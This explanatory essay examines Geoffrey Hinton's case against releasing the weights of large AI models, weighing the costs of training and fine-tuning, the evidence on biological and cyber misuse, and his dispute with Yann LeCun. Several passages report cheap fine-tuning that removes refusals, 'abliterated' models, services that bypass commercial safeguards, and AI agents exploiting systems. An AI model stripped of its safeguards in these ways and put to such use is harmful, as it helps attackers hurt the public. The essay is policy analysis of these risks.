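# Geoffrey Hinton's opposition to releasing the weights of large AI models

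## What Hinton has said about releasing weights, and how it differs from his own practice

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his research on neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots. He left Google in spring 2023 and has since spent much of his time warning about AI. One of his warnings is about companies that let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Meta was for years the best known of these companies. Others keep their models on their own computers and let people use them as a service. Hinton thinks releasing the weights of large models is crazy, because criminals can then adapt them, and he has likened it to selling nuclear weapons in a shop. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, is among the best-known defenders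 of release.

Hinton's opposition to releasing weights can seem at odds with his own practice, because he built his career on published research and his most famous network came with public code. How much the two conflict depends on what weights are and what else a developer can publish about a model.

### What a developer hands over

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit pushes another to switch on or stay off. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton gave the political scientist Yascha Mounk the example of a unit that detects a vertical edge in a picture. The unit takes input from six pixels, three on the left and three on the right. Each left-hand connection has a weight of +1 and each right-hand one a weight of −1. If the left pixels are bright (1) and the right ones dark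 (0), the weighted inputs add up to 3 and the unit switches on. If both sides are equally bright, they add up to 0 and it stays off. With other weights, the same unit would detect something else or nothing at all. Hinton says the biggest language models have about a trillion weights.

Training a model begins with random weights and changes them little by little. The crudest method, which Hinton described mainly to show how slow it would be, is to raise a single weight slightly, check whether the network does better on a few hundred examples, keep the change if it does, and go on to the next weight. For a large network, that would take billions of years. Backpropagation, a method Hinton helped introduce in the 1980s, calculates which way each weight should move for all the weights together. Even so, training a large model takes enormous amounts of data and computing. In *The Godfather of AI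 weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*, Buntz (2024) puts the cost at upwards of $100 million.

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a small set of new examples. It costs a small fraction of what the original training did, because the weights already hold the results of that training. It can make a model better at reading X-rays or writing in Welsh, but it can also undo a developer's safeguards. If a company has trained its model to refuse requests for malware, someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Someone who uses the model through the company's service can do only what the service allows.

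People often call the release of weights "open source", a software term that fits it poorly. Hinton tends to do this too, as do most of the journalists who quote him. A programmer can read source code and change a line of it, but a neural network is different. Hinton explained why in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. Someone writes a program that tells the network how to learn, but the finished system gets its structure from the data, not from a programmer. A person who downloads the weights can therefore run and retrain the model without learning how the developer made it. An open-source release in the strict sense would also include what one needs to study and rebuild the system, such as the training code and an account of the data. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab describes its own open-weight models as ones that anyone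 can "own, run, and customize", and it concedes that release is irreversible.

### Papers, code and a decade at Google

In June 2024 Hinton reviewed his career for a history project at the University of Edinburgh, where he had started as a graduate student in 1972. The contributions he listed are nearly all methods, including Boltzmann machines ("a great idea that never worked that well"), representing a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and backpropagation. He also recalled that in 2009 two of his students showed that neural networks were slightly better than the existing technology at one part of speech recognition. By 2012 Google had turned that work into a product on its Android phones, with what he called lots of clever engineering.

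In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that convinced most of the field that neural networks worked. In their paper, they described the design and pointed readers to free code for training such networks on graphics cards. They trained AlexNet in less than a week on two consumer cards, using labelled pictures from a database that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had assembled for other researchers. A capable graduate student with the paper, the code and the pictures could therefore produce similar weights in about a week, so in this case publishing the method came close to publishing the network.

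The openness had limits even then. Hinton told the hosts of Tech Stuff's *The Story* (2025) that the three of them founded a company to own six patent applications and then auctioned it by email. Google won with a bid of $44 million, beating Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind. "Mainly we were selling ourselves," he said. Although anyone could read the paper, four companies still bid for the people who knew how to make its method work. The purchase also gave Google the original AlexNet code, which it let the Computer History Museum in California publish in March 2025.

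With large language models, turning a method into a finished set of weights now takes a huge amount of work. Hinton's example, in the conversation with Mounk, is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and on which OpenAI based ChatGPT. OpenAI got the idea for free, but it still had to gather the data, pay for the computing and spend years on engineering. A criminal gang that downloads the weights of a finished model avoids almost all the work it would face if it had only the transformer paper. Someone can consistently support publishing methods and oppose publishing weights, and this seems to be roughly Hinton's position.

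What Hinton now recommends for large models is also close to what Google did while he worked there. The company published a lot of research but withheld the weights of its largest language models, such as PaLM. There is little reason to think that Hinton took part in the decision about PaLM, since he worked only half-time and stayed in Toronto, where Google helped him set up a small lab for basic research. But he didn't object to it afterwards, and in the speech that Buntz reported, he said that Google had "acted very responsibly". His current view is therefore not a dramatic change from open science to secrecy.

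SimCLRv2, an image-recognition system that Hinton and four Google colleagues described in 2020, came with trained weights that anyone could download, so he evidently had no objection to releasing weights as such. But a system that sorts pictures is of little use to someone who wants to write malware or design a virus, and his later complaints are all about "big" or "large" models.

Hinton's opposition to releasing weights suits Google, which earns money from closed models, so his reasons for leaving the company bear on whether his view is independent. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he calls the story of the honest scientist who had to quit to tell the truth "a myth". He says he left because he was 75, kept forgetting things when he programmed, and wanted to retire; his wish to talk about risks at a particular meeting determined only the exact timing. His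 boss had offered to let him stay, work on safety and say what he liked, but Hinton declined because he thought that anyone who takes a company's money ends up censoring himself. His refusal is some evidence of independence, though ten years inside Google may still have shaped his idea of responsible conduct.

His estimate of the danger clearly did change. In May 2023 he said he used to think machines more intelligent than people were 50 to 100 years away, but now thought they were five to 20 years away. His remarks on open models begin in the same month.

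### His statements in order

In May 2023, a few weeks after he left Google, Hinton lectured at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His earliest remarks on releasing weights that are easy to find come from that lecture. Open models were in the news because of Meta's language model LLaMA. On the AXRP podcast episode *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Ladish, who works on AI security, recalled that Meta at first let researchers request the weights, and that within a couple of weeks someone had put them on a file-sharing network where anyone could get them. At that time, no more capable language model had publicly available weights. Meta's deliberate public release, Llama 2, did not come until July.

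Tech Monitor, which covered the lecture, described the leak as one of "source code", an example of the confusion over terms. It quotes Hinton as saying that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things" with AI. He thought it might work out better if a few big companies, preferably in several countries, developed the technology and ways of controlling it at the same time. He wanted someone to force those companies to put a lot of work into checking the safety of their models. His argument is still imprecise here, since he doesn't mention weights or fine-tuning, and "crazies" could mean malicious people or merely reckless ones. His remark that open-sourcing everything would be a very quick way to discover how AI can go wrong applies at least as well to reckless people.

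In Toronto on 9 February 2024, Hinton told a conference of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", the electronics chain, because bad actors could then fine-tune them for all sorts of bad things (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*). He urged regulators to stop it. Balakrishnan and McIntyre wrote that he wanted to close off "source code", but fine-tuning a finished model requires its weights, so he must have meant the weights. Their article doesn't specify how big a model has to be before the ban applies, which a regulator would need to know.

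In the same speech he rejected the idea of slowing AI down. He had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments, and Fortune (2023) reported him calling a pause "utterly unrealistic" in the month of the Cambridge lecture. His reason in Toronto was that too much money now pushes people to go faster. In the reported remarks, Hinton didn't address why the same money wouldn't defeat a ban on releasing weights. A plausible reply is that a pause would require every developer to give up something profitable, while a ban on release would require no sacrifice from companies that sell access to closed models, as several of the leading developers did. The burden would fall on Meta and others who had built their strategy on release, and on the people who use their models.

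At the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, Hinton put the argument in terms of cost. Buntz's report has the clearest version of it. Hinton said most criminal groups couldn't come close to paying to train a large model, but if a company releases the weights, they can "grab those weights and fine-tune it" and then carry out terrible cyberattacks. This claim is much narrower than the one about crazies, because Hinton specifies who he worries about, what they lack, and how a release supplies it.

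The Nobel Prize organisation interviewed Hinton in Stockholm on 6 December 2024 and asked about the greatest risks of AI. He began with misuse by people, first mentioning cyberattacks and then the design of viruses like the one that causes Covid. He expected designing such viruses to become relatively easy soon, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He said that access to the weights of a large model makes this much easier because people can fine-tune the model. Developers had begun to publish such weights anyway, he said, "which I think is crazy".

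The only figure he gave in this part of the interview was that phishing attacks, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, had gone up by 1,200% in the previous year, probably in large part because of language models. The figure is weak evidence about the effect of releasing weights, because criminals can also write phishing emails with closed chatbots, and he didn't separate those cases from ones involving open models. A defender of openness could use a point he made a little later. Hinton was less worried than others about biased AI systems because one can freeze a model's weights and measure its bias, which is impossible with a person. He didn't connect this to releasing weights, but outsiders can be sure that a model stays frozen only if they have their own copy.

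Hinton has used a nuclear comparison since 2023, when he also argued with LeCun about open models on X. He seems to have begun later to compare the weights to fissile material, the hard-to-get ingredient, rather than to the finished bomb. The earliest traceable use of this version is in an interview with Curt Jaimungal, published on 18 January 2025 as Theories of Everything's *Why the Godfather of AI Now Fears His Creation* (2025).

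Hinton's comparison to nuclear weapons applies to releasing weights, not to AI as a whole. In the Tech Stuff interview, from February 2025, he contrasted himself with Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb, partly by arguing that bombs are good only for destruction while most uses of AI are very good. He repeated the point on One Decision that July, as a reason nobody will stop AI's development.

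Hinton's One Decision interview in July 2025 also exposes a difficulty in what he had said at Cambridge. He still hoped that the people with the most resources would build powerful, benevolent AI that would keep bad actors' malicious AI under control. But when discussing who controls AI now, he called Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg oligarchs and made clear that he didn't trust them. If weights stay private, men like these keep the technology, although Zuckerberg is an awkward example because his company was the one giving weights away. Hinton's remedy is political. He wants the public to push politicians towards regulation as hard as the technology companies push them away from it, and he compared this with climate change and the oil companies.

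The summaries of Hinton's three most recent interviews, from autumn 2026, do not mention weights. In the Guardian on 13 October, he said that people have only a couple of years to adapt to the "alien beings" they are creating (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In the same paper on 3 November, he warned that AI could cause a major incident before the end of 2027, for example by temporarily knocking out power supplies or financial systems (Booth, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). Kennedy reported a similar warning on 20 November (2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

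Two measures that Hinton backed in October bear directly on the release of weights, so he has not necessarily dropped the subject. In a podcast interview on 6 October, according to a Chinese-language account, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he argued that developers of the most capable models should have to prove them safe before release, with independent evaluation, much as drug companies must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration. On 13 October, he and about 400 scientists signed an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record when containment fails. A regulator who approves a closed model by mistake can order the company to switch it off, but approval of an open-weight model could not be reversed in this way, and it is hard to see how anyone could contain a file that thousands of strangers have already copied.

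## The fissile material argument, tested step by step

Hinton's comparison of weights to fissile material is about which part of the job is hard. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes an industrial effort that only governments have managed. Someone who could buy the material in a shop would still have engineering to do, but the hardest part would be over. Hinton thinks training is the equivalent hard part for a large model. Written out as steps, his argument is roughly this:

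1. Training a capable model costs between $100 million and $1 billion.
2. That cost is the main thing that keeps criminals and terrorists from having one.
3. A company that releases the weights hands them the finished product.
4. Fine-tuning then turns the model to harmful ends at very little cost.
5. So release removes the main thing that was stopping them.

Nobody disputes that releasing the weights hands over the finished product, since the weights are that product. The claim that fine-tuning is cheap also holds up well. Most of the doubt is about whether the cost of training holds bad actors back, because few of them ever planned to train a model and many can get access to one in other ways.

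### What it costs to train a model and to fine-tune it

Meta's Llama 2 is a good worked example because the costs of training and fine-tuning it are both public. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, started from Meta's figure for training the largest version, 1,720,320 hours of work on a single graphics processor. A server with eight such processors rented for about $15 to $25 an hour at the time, so the 215,040 server-hours would cost between $3.2 million and $5.4 million. That is at least 16,000 times the $200 an outside developer later spent fine-tuning the model to stop refusing requests.

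That fits Hinton's comparison, because the input is costly and the last step is cheap, but the total is far below his $100 million. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also put the cost of Llama 2 at under $5 million, compared with a reported $100 million or more for OpenAI's closed GPT-4. A successful ransomware gang could find $5 million, but it would have more trouble hiring people who know how to train a model. Gopal and colleagues point out that renting enough processors at the same time is difficult too. So money was only part of the obstacle in 2023, and for Llama 2 it was a smaller part than one would expect from Hinton's figures.

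Hinton's argument depends on how much it costs to train a model that can do serious damage. If a $5 million model couldn't do much harm, criminals gained little from getting it free. His case gets stronger as companies release more expensive and capable models, and weaker wherever training becomes cheap, as Narayanan and Kapoor say it already has for image generators.

The last step, removing a model's safeguards, cost at most a few hundred dollars more for a near-frontier model in 2026 than for Llama 2 in 2023. In April 2026 researchers from several institutions published an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, they found it about as capable as the closed models GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 at tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. One of the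 researchers fine-tuned it with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. A summary titled *Kimi K2.5* reports that its refusals fell from 100% to 5% and that it kept its core abilities.

### Whether developers can make safeguards last

A developer could answer Hinton by making the last step harder, and researchers have tried to do this. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports that ordinary safeguards broke after a few fine-tuning steps, each a small round of changes to the weights. The method it proposes withstood hundreds of steps in tests against 26 attacks. That is a big improvement, but hundreds of steps is still a tiny fraction of the work of training a model. Later defences have also had trouble, as the title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) indicates. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude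 in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at most make removing the safeguards laborious.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data looks more promising. Someone who removes such a model's refusals gains little, because the model contains little dangerous knowledge. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, and one filtering method used less than 1% as much computing as training did. However, they also cite a test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, in which filtering did not work. The effect seems to last better when filtering removes a whole field of science rather than a narrow topic. It is unclear whether filtering can help prevent hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the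 same knowledge.

If filtering became reliable, Hinton's argument would apply only to some large models. A well-filtered model would be like the low-enriched uranium in power stations, which is useful but can't be made into a bomb without a lot more work.

Many developers build few safeguards into their models in the first place. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes large differences in safety practice between developers and no common standard. Where a model does refuse, someone has often already removed the refusals. The hosting site Hugging Face had more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has edited so that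 they no longer refuse, in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. A criminal who downloads one doesn't need to fine-tune it, so the last step can be even cheaper than Hinton supposes.

Closed models are vulnerable to fine-tuning too. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models through a service, and *Illusory Safety* (2025) used this to remove safeguards from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as from the open-weight DeepSeek R1. But the company can still see who is using its model and for what, and can cut them off. Hadley (2026) makes this point about terrorists in *Guardrails Under Test*.

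### What release adds in biology

Hinton in effect compares a gang that has the weights with a gang that has no model. Critics think the right comparison is with a gang that has a search engine, a library and a subscription to a closed chatbot. They use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. This risk could be small even if Hinton is right about costs.

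In 2023, Gopal and colleagues ran an early experiment on biological misuse as a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They gave 17 people, ranging from complete beginners in biology to graduate students in synthetic biology, one to three hours to find out how someone might obtain the 1918 pandemic flu virus. They chose that virus because people today have immunity to its descendants, so it would probably fail to spread. The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, Meta's own and one a developer had fine-tuned to stop refusing, and could also search the web.

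The researchers told participants to play a bioterrorist who is completely open about their purpose. Even Llama 2 could recognise requests that blatant, so the researchers could use it to imitate future models with reliable safeguards. Meta's version almost always refused. The fine-tuned version nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found it much more useful. Nobody got all the information they needed, though one person came very close, and the models' invented facts and references wasted a lot of people's time.

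In the experiment, fine-tuning unlocked what the model already knew. The researchers then spent about $20 tuning the unrestricted model further on virology papers, but its answers didn't get noticeably better. Hinton tends to talk as if bad actors could easily use fine-tuning both to unlock a model's knowledge and to add to it.

The hackathon had no comparison group using only ordinary search, so it can't show how much the model helped. Gopal and colleagues accept that the information was available elsewhere, but reply that a model makes it much easier to find and understand, and that future models will do this better. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

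In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they and a larger team had reviewed the evidence and found very little evidence that open language models help bad actors more than closed models do, or even more than tools that don't use AI. They noted that the information in the MIT study was widely available online, some of it on Wikipedia. They also cited a study by RAND, an American research institute, that included the missing comparison group. In a simulated exercise, people with access to models did no better at developing biological weapons than people who had only the internet.

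The RAND result seriously weakens the claim that Llama 2 was already like fissile material. It is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026, which make fewer mistakes and know far more. The Kimi K2.5 evaluation suggested that the model's abilities, combined with its few refusals, might help malicious people create weapons. But it tested what the model knows and will answer, not what an amateur can do in a laboratory. Several people at the hackathon concluded that the task was feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills, and downloading a model doesn't give anyone those skills. In biology, then, the main constraint is probably laboratory skill rather than the cost of training a model, although a model that tutors well enough might help people acquire that skill.

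OpenAI used something like the marginal-risk test when it decided to release gpt-oss in 2025. It deliberately fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the result was no more dangerous than existing models. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this standard shifts as new models come out. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests, and the next developer can count those as existing models too. Each release can pass by adding only a little danger, while the total keeps growing. This objection seems right, and it means that low marginal risk is a reason to permit a particular release but a poor basis for a permanent policy.

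The clearest evidence that open weights add harm concerns image generators. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the alarm about language models is overdone, say that people have widely used offshoots of the open model Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent. When users made such images of Taylor Swift with a Microsoft product, the company quickly fixed the product, which nobody can do for a model on a stranger's computer. Casper and colleagues add that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The harm comes from the lack of any control after release and has little to do with the high training cost that Hinton's argument depends on, because image generators are cheap to train.

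### What attackers have done with open models

The evidence on hacking is more recent and mostly favours Hinton. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. One test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network had no active defenders. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which rates the model's hacking ability as close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

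Open models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. For a gang that tries thousands of targets, this difference may matter more than the cost of training, since the gang would not pay to train a model anyway.

Criminals don't depend on open weights, however. Lawfare describes a hacker with little apparent expertise who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and met very little resistance. Google Cloud has reported on Xanthorox, an underground service that claims to run its own model but relies on commercial ones whose safeguards it has bypassed. The false claim suggests that customers would prefer a model that no company can watch or switch off.

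Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking software originally written for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Such resellers offer illicit access to models that run on someone else's servers. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited only known weaknesses, and the agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

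This is some of the strongest official evidence for Hinton's worry, but in the published accounts the NCSC didn't say how many of the attackers used open models and how many bought access from resellers. If nobody had released any weights, some of those who used open models would presumably have gone to resellers instead, where they would pay more and risk losing access. The trend is also very new. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of software flaws that AI was helping to uncover.

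Eric Loui of the American security company CrowdStrike said that it tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. Loui said that even older open models such as DeepSeek's can be powerful in the right hands, and that their safeguards are easy to overcome. Hinton describes a gang that downloads weights and fine-tunes them, but many attackers evidently overcome the safeguards without retraining, and these groups mostly seem to connect an unmodified model to good hacking software.

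Some of the heaviest users could have paid for training anyway. According to OODA Loop's *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began to give routine work to AI. The researchers couldn't always identify the model, but DeepSeek's were popular because they perform well and users can customise them. A government can afford $100 million, so the cost of training can't be what was holding its hackers back. If they choose open models, they do so because these are convenient and adaptable.

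The evidence on terrorists is still anecdotal. NPR mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" model. Nobody has shown that the model gave this person any information a search engine would not have.

### Copies, peaceful uses and hardware

Uranium is a physical substance, so governments can weigh it, guard it and notice when some goes missing. Weights are a file, and copying a file costs almost nothing. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month of OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model. In this respect releasing weights is worse than selling fissile material, since a single release can supply everyone indefinitely. Keeping weights secret is also harder than guarding uranium, because one leaked copy is enough for the whole world, while a thief needs kilograms of uranium to make a bomb.

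The fissile comparison accounts for AI's benefits better than Hinton's earlier comparison to buying nuclear weapons, because uranium also fuels power stations. Gopal and colleagues draw a similar parallel, writing that societies don't give the public access to nuclear reactors even though open experimentation might improve them. But people get nearly all the benefit of a reactor from the electricity it supplies, and hardly anyone has a use for uranium at home. People can also get much of the benefit of an AI model through a closed service, but not all of it. AISI points out that users of open models can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own tasks, and that some safety research requires the weights.

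The largest models also need a lot of hardware, which gives some protection that Hinton's argument leaves out. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. Holding that in memory would take 20 processors of the kind Meta used for Llama 2 or, with some working space, three of the eight-processor servers in the cost example. Few amateurs could buy these servers, but at 2023 prices they could rent them for $45 to $75 an hour, so the hardware is little more than an inconvenience for a criminal gang.

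Authorities could, however, restrict renting. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that users have to get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban could reach. A ban would not reach offshore providers or people with small models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a $400 laptop is now enough to strip a model of its safeguards at home. That laptop could not hold Kimi K3, but Lawfare notes that straightforward hacking no longer needs a frontier model. Hardware costs therefore mainly limit uses that require the very largest models and do very little to prevent everyday cybercrime.

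## The dispute with Yann LeCun and the case made by defenders of open models

Releasing weights could help some criminals and still be the right policy, if it also does enough good or prevents something worse. Yann LeCun thinks it does both, and that people exaggerate the harm. He and Hinton shared a Turing Award, so neither can easily dismiss the other as not understanding the technology.

### LeCun's part in Meta's releases

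By his own account, LeCun strongly influenced Meta's decision to give its models away. After ChatGPT came out, Mark Zuckerberg asked him to develop a language model for Meta, and he agreed on condition that it would be open and free, according to Windows Central. In his account of what followed, reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, Meta's leaders debated every week whether to release Llama 2. LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued vehemently for it, and Zuckerberg finally said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how."

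In a 2023 post preserved in a collection on Hugging Face, LeCun wrote that interest in the first LLaMA had convinced Meta's leadership that the benefits of releasing Llama 2 would far outweigh the risks. The first LLaMA's weights had leaked, so the leak may have helped bring about the deliberate release of Llama 2.

LeCun's position at Meta weakened in 2025, when Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work and had him report to Alexandr Wang, a newly hired executive (Fortune, 2025). LeCun left to start a company, AMI Labs, and Meta has since moved towards closed models. He still makes the same case for openness, so loyalty to his employer can't have been his only reason for making it.

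### The exchange on X in 2023

The third winner of the 2018 award, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, argued with LeCun first. In autumn 2023 LeCun called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists who trusted the technology to speak up. Bengio replied that nobody yet knew how to design safe, powerful AI, and he likened open-sourcing it to handing out dangerous weapons, according to VentureBeat. LeCun rejected the comparison.

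Hinton joined the dispute in response to a remark by Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain. Ng had told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they didn't want to compete with open source. LeCun sided with Ng, but said in a post that VentureBeat quoted that some technology leaders were genuinely worried. He said they had a superiority complex and thought AI was safe only in their own hands.

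Hinton replied to Ng on X that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which didn't fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy. LeCun responded that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes both posts. Hinton's evidence looks weaker now, because he has since said that he left mainly to retire. But LeCun's reply didn't depend on Hinton's motives, since someone sincere can still help a company that wants less competition.

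Hinton's best-known contribution came within a few days of this. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," he wrote, adding that the good guys would always have bigger ones than the bad guys. Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* links the joke to LeCun's question about whether Skynet, the murderous AI in the Terminator films, could have taken over if it had been open source. Hinton was more likely answering another of LeCun's posts from those days, which claimed that open source platforms "*increase* safety and security", because his wording is closer to that post.

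LeCun replied that AI "is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities", so he couldn't see how the analogy was relevant. He had objected to nuclear comparisons in almost the same words a little earlier. His objection is partly fair, and Hinton has since drawn the same contrast between bombs and AI. But Hinton was mocking the idea that a dangerous thing becomes safer when everyone has it, and the designers' intentions are irrelevant to that.

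Fei-Fei Li, who shared a stage with Hinton and Ng at the Ai4 conference in August 2026, offered a better nuclear comparison than either of them. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that she said nuclear physicists generally publish their science openly, while governments tightly control materials like uranium. Li was arguing against the choice between "open" and "closed", not for restrictions on weights, but her example matches Hinton's practice of publishing methods while opposing the release of large models.

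### Whether today's models are dangerous

LeCun's first reason for openness is that language models can't do much harm. In 2023 he wrote that a model might save a would-be bioterrorist a bit of time compared with a search engine, but the person would still have to do the hard laboratory work. The evidence on biology has mostly supported him so far, though that support is weaker for the newest models.

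He repeated the argument in a 2026 speech to the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). He said that language models store facts and repeat them at the right moment, and are "not very smart". He made exceptions for coding and mathematics, where a model can invent new things because a computer can check whether a program or a theorem is correct.

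The exception for coding is a serious problem for LeCun's argument. Hacking is largely a matter of code, and an attacker can automatically check whether a break-in worked. By LeCun's own reasoning, language models should therefore become inventive at hacking. Even if he is right that they will never reach human-level intelligence, they could still be unsafe to release, because a model doesn't need to be able to run a household robot to be useful to a criminal.

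At Ai4, Hinton recently cited research at the University of Toronto on a computer worm that uses language models. An ordinary worm looks for the same security flaw on every machine, but this one "looks around and finds a new security flaw", so it can keep spreading. Hinton also expects AI to become smarter than the best humans in anywhere from a few years to 20 years, according to WAV Group's *AI Legends* (2026). LeCun thinks it will take much longer than two or three years, so their forecasts overlap more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Hinton's argument about criminals doesn't depend on either forecast, because it requires only a model that is good at hacking.

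LeCun also argues that defenders will have their own AI. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," he told the journalist Billy Perrigo. He compared the good AIs, which he said would be smarter, to a society's police and armies. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun answered that many Americans own extremely powerful weapons, and Perrigo asked whether that was going well.

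Hinton can't easily object to this, because he too hopes that benevolent AI will control the malicious kind. Both men are counting on the good side to have better models. They disagree about whether its lead will be big enough if companies release strong models that the other side can also use. In hacking, the lead was only months in mid-2026, and many organisations take longer than that to fix known weaknesses.

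### Whether a few companies would control AI

LeCun considers it more dangerous for a handful of companies to control AI than for criminals to have it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, had made a similar argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), his essay on proposals to license AI development. He argued that if AI turns out to be as powerful as people fear, restricting it to a few companies and governments would give them enormous power over everyone else. Hinton also fears how powerful AI could become, but he sees this as a reason not to release the weights.

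The owner of a closed model can also change its terms, raise its price or cut off a user's access, but nobody can do this to a person who already has a model's weights. Hinton objects to releasing weights because it can't be undone, while Howard and LeCun see that permanence as one of the benefits.

Hinton's answer is regulation. At Ai4 he said companies should at least have to test powerful systems before release and give the government the results. "Developing AI is like the accelerator. Regulation is like the steering wheel," he said, and the public can't leave the steering to people like Elon Musk and Zuckerberg. Regulation would deal with careless companies but do little about a government that uses its influence over them for its own purposes. According to Fast Company Middle East, Zuckerberg raised this danger in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026, arguing that a few big companies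 working closely with the government to control powerful closed models would be more dangerous than wide distribution.

A better reply for Hinton is that releasing weights spreads power less than it seems to, because running the largest models requires a lot of expensive hardware. Nathan Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models who has worked at the Allen Institute for AI, offers some support for this. In part of an August 2025 podcast, *The Open Source AI Question*, Wright and Lambert (2025) discussed Hinton's case against open models and Lambert's campaign for more American ones. Lambert has since written, in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026), that the true long-term benefit of open models is intelligence as a cheap commodity, and that this is very far off while computing is in such short supply.

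If so, the owners of the big data centres will keep much of their power whether or not anyone releases weights. But open models give customers alternatives, since many companies can rent out the same model and compete on price. This limits the power of closed-model developers, though less than LeCun's warnings about control of AI suggest.

### Cultural and political diversity

LeCun's UN speech was mostly about culture. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and he says no assistant can be unbiased. If all the assistants came from a few companies in the United States and China, those companies' languages, values and politics would shape what everyone else reads. He wants many assistants for the same reason a democracy needs many newspapers.

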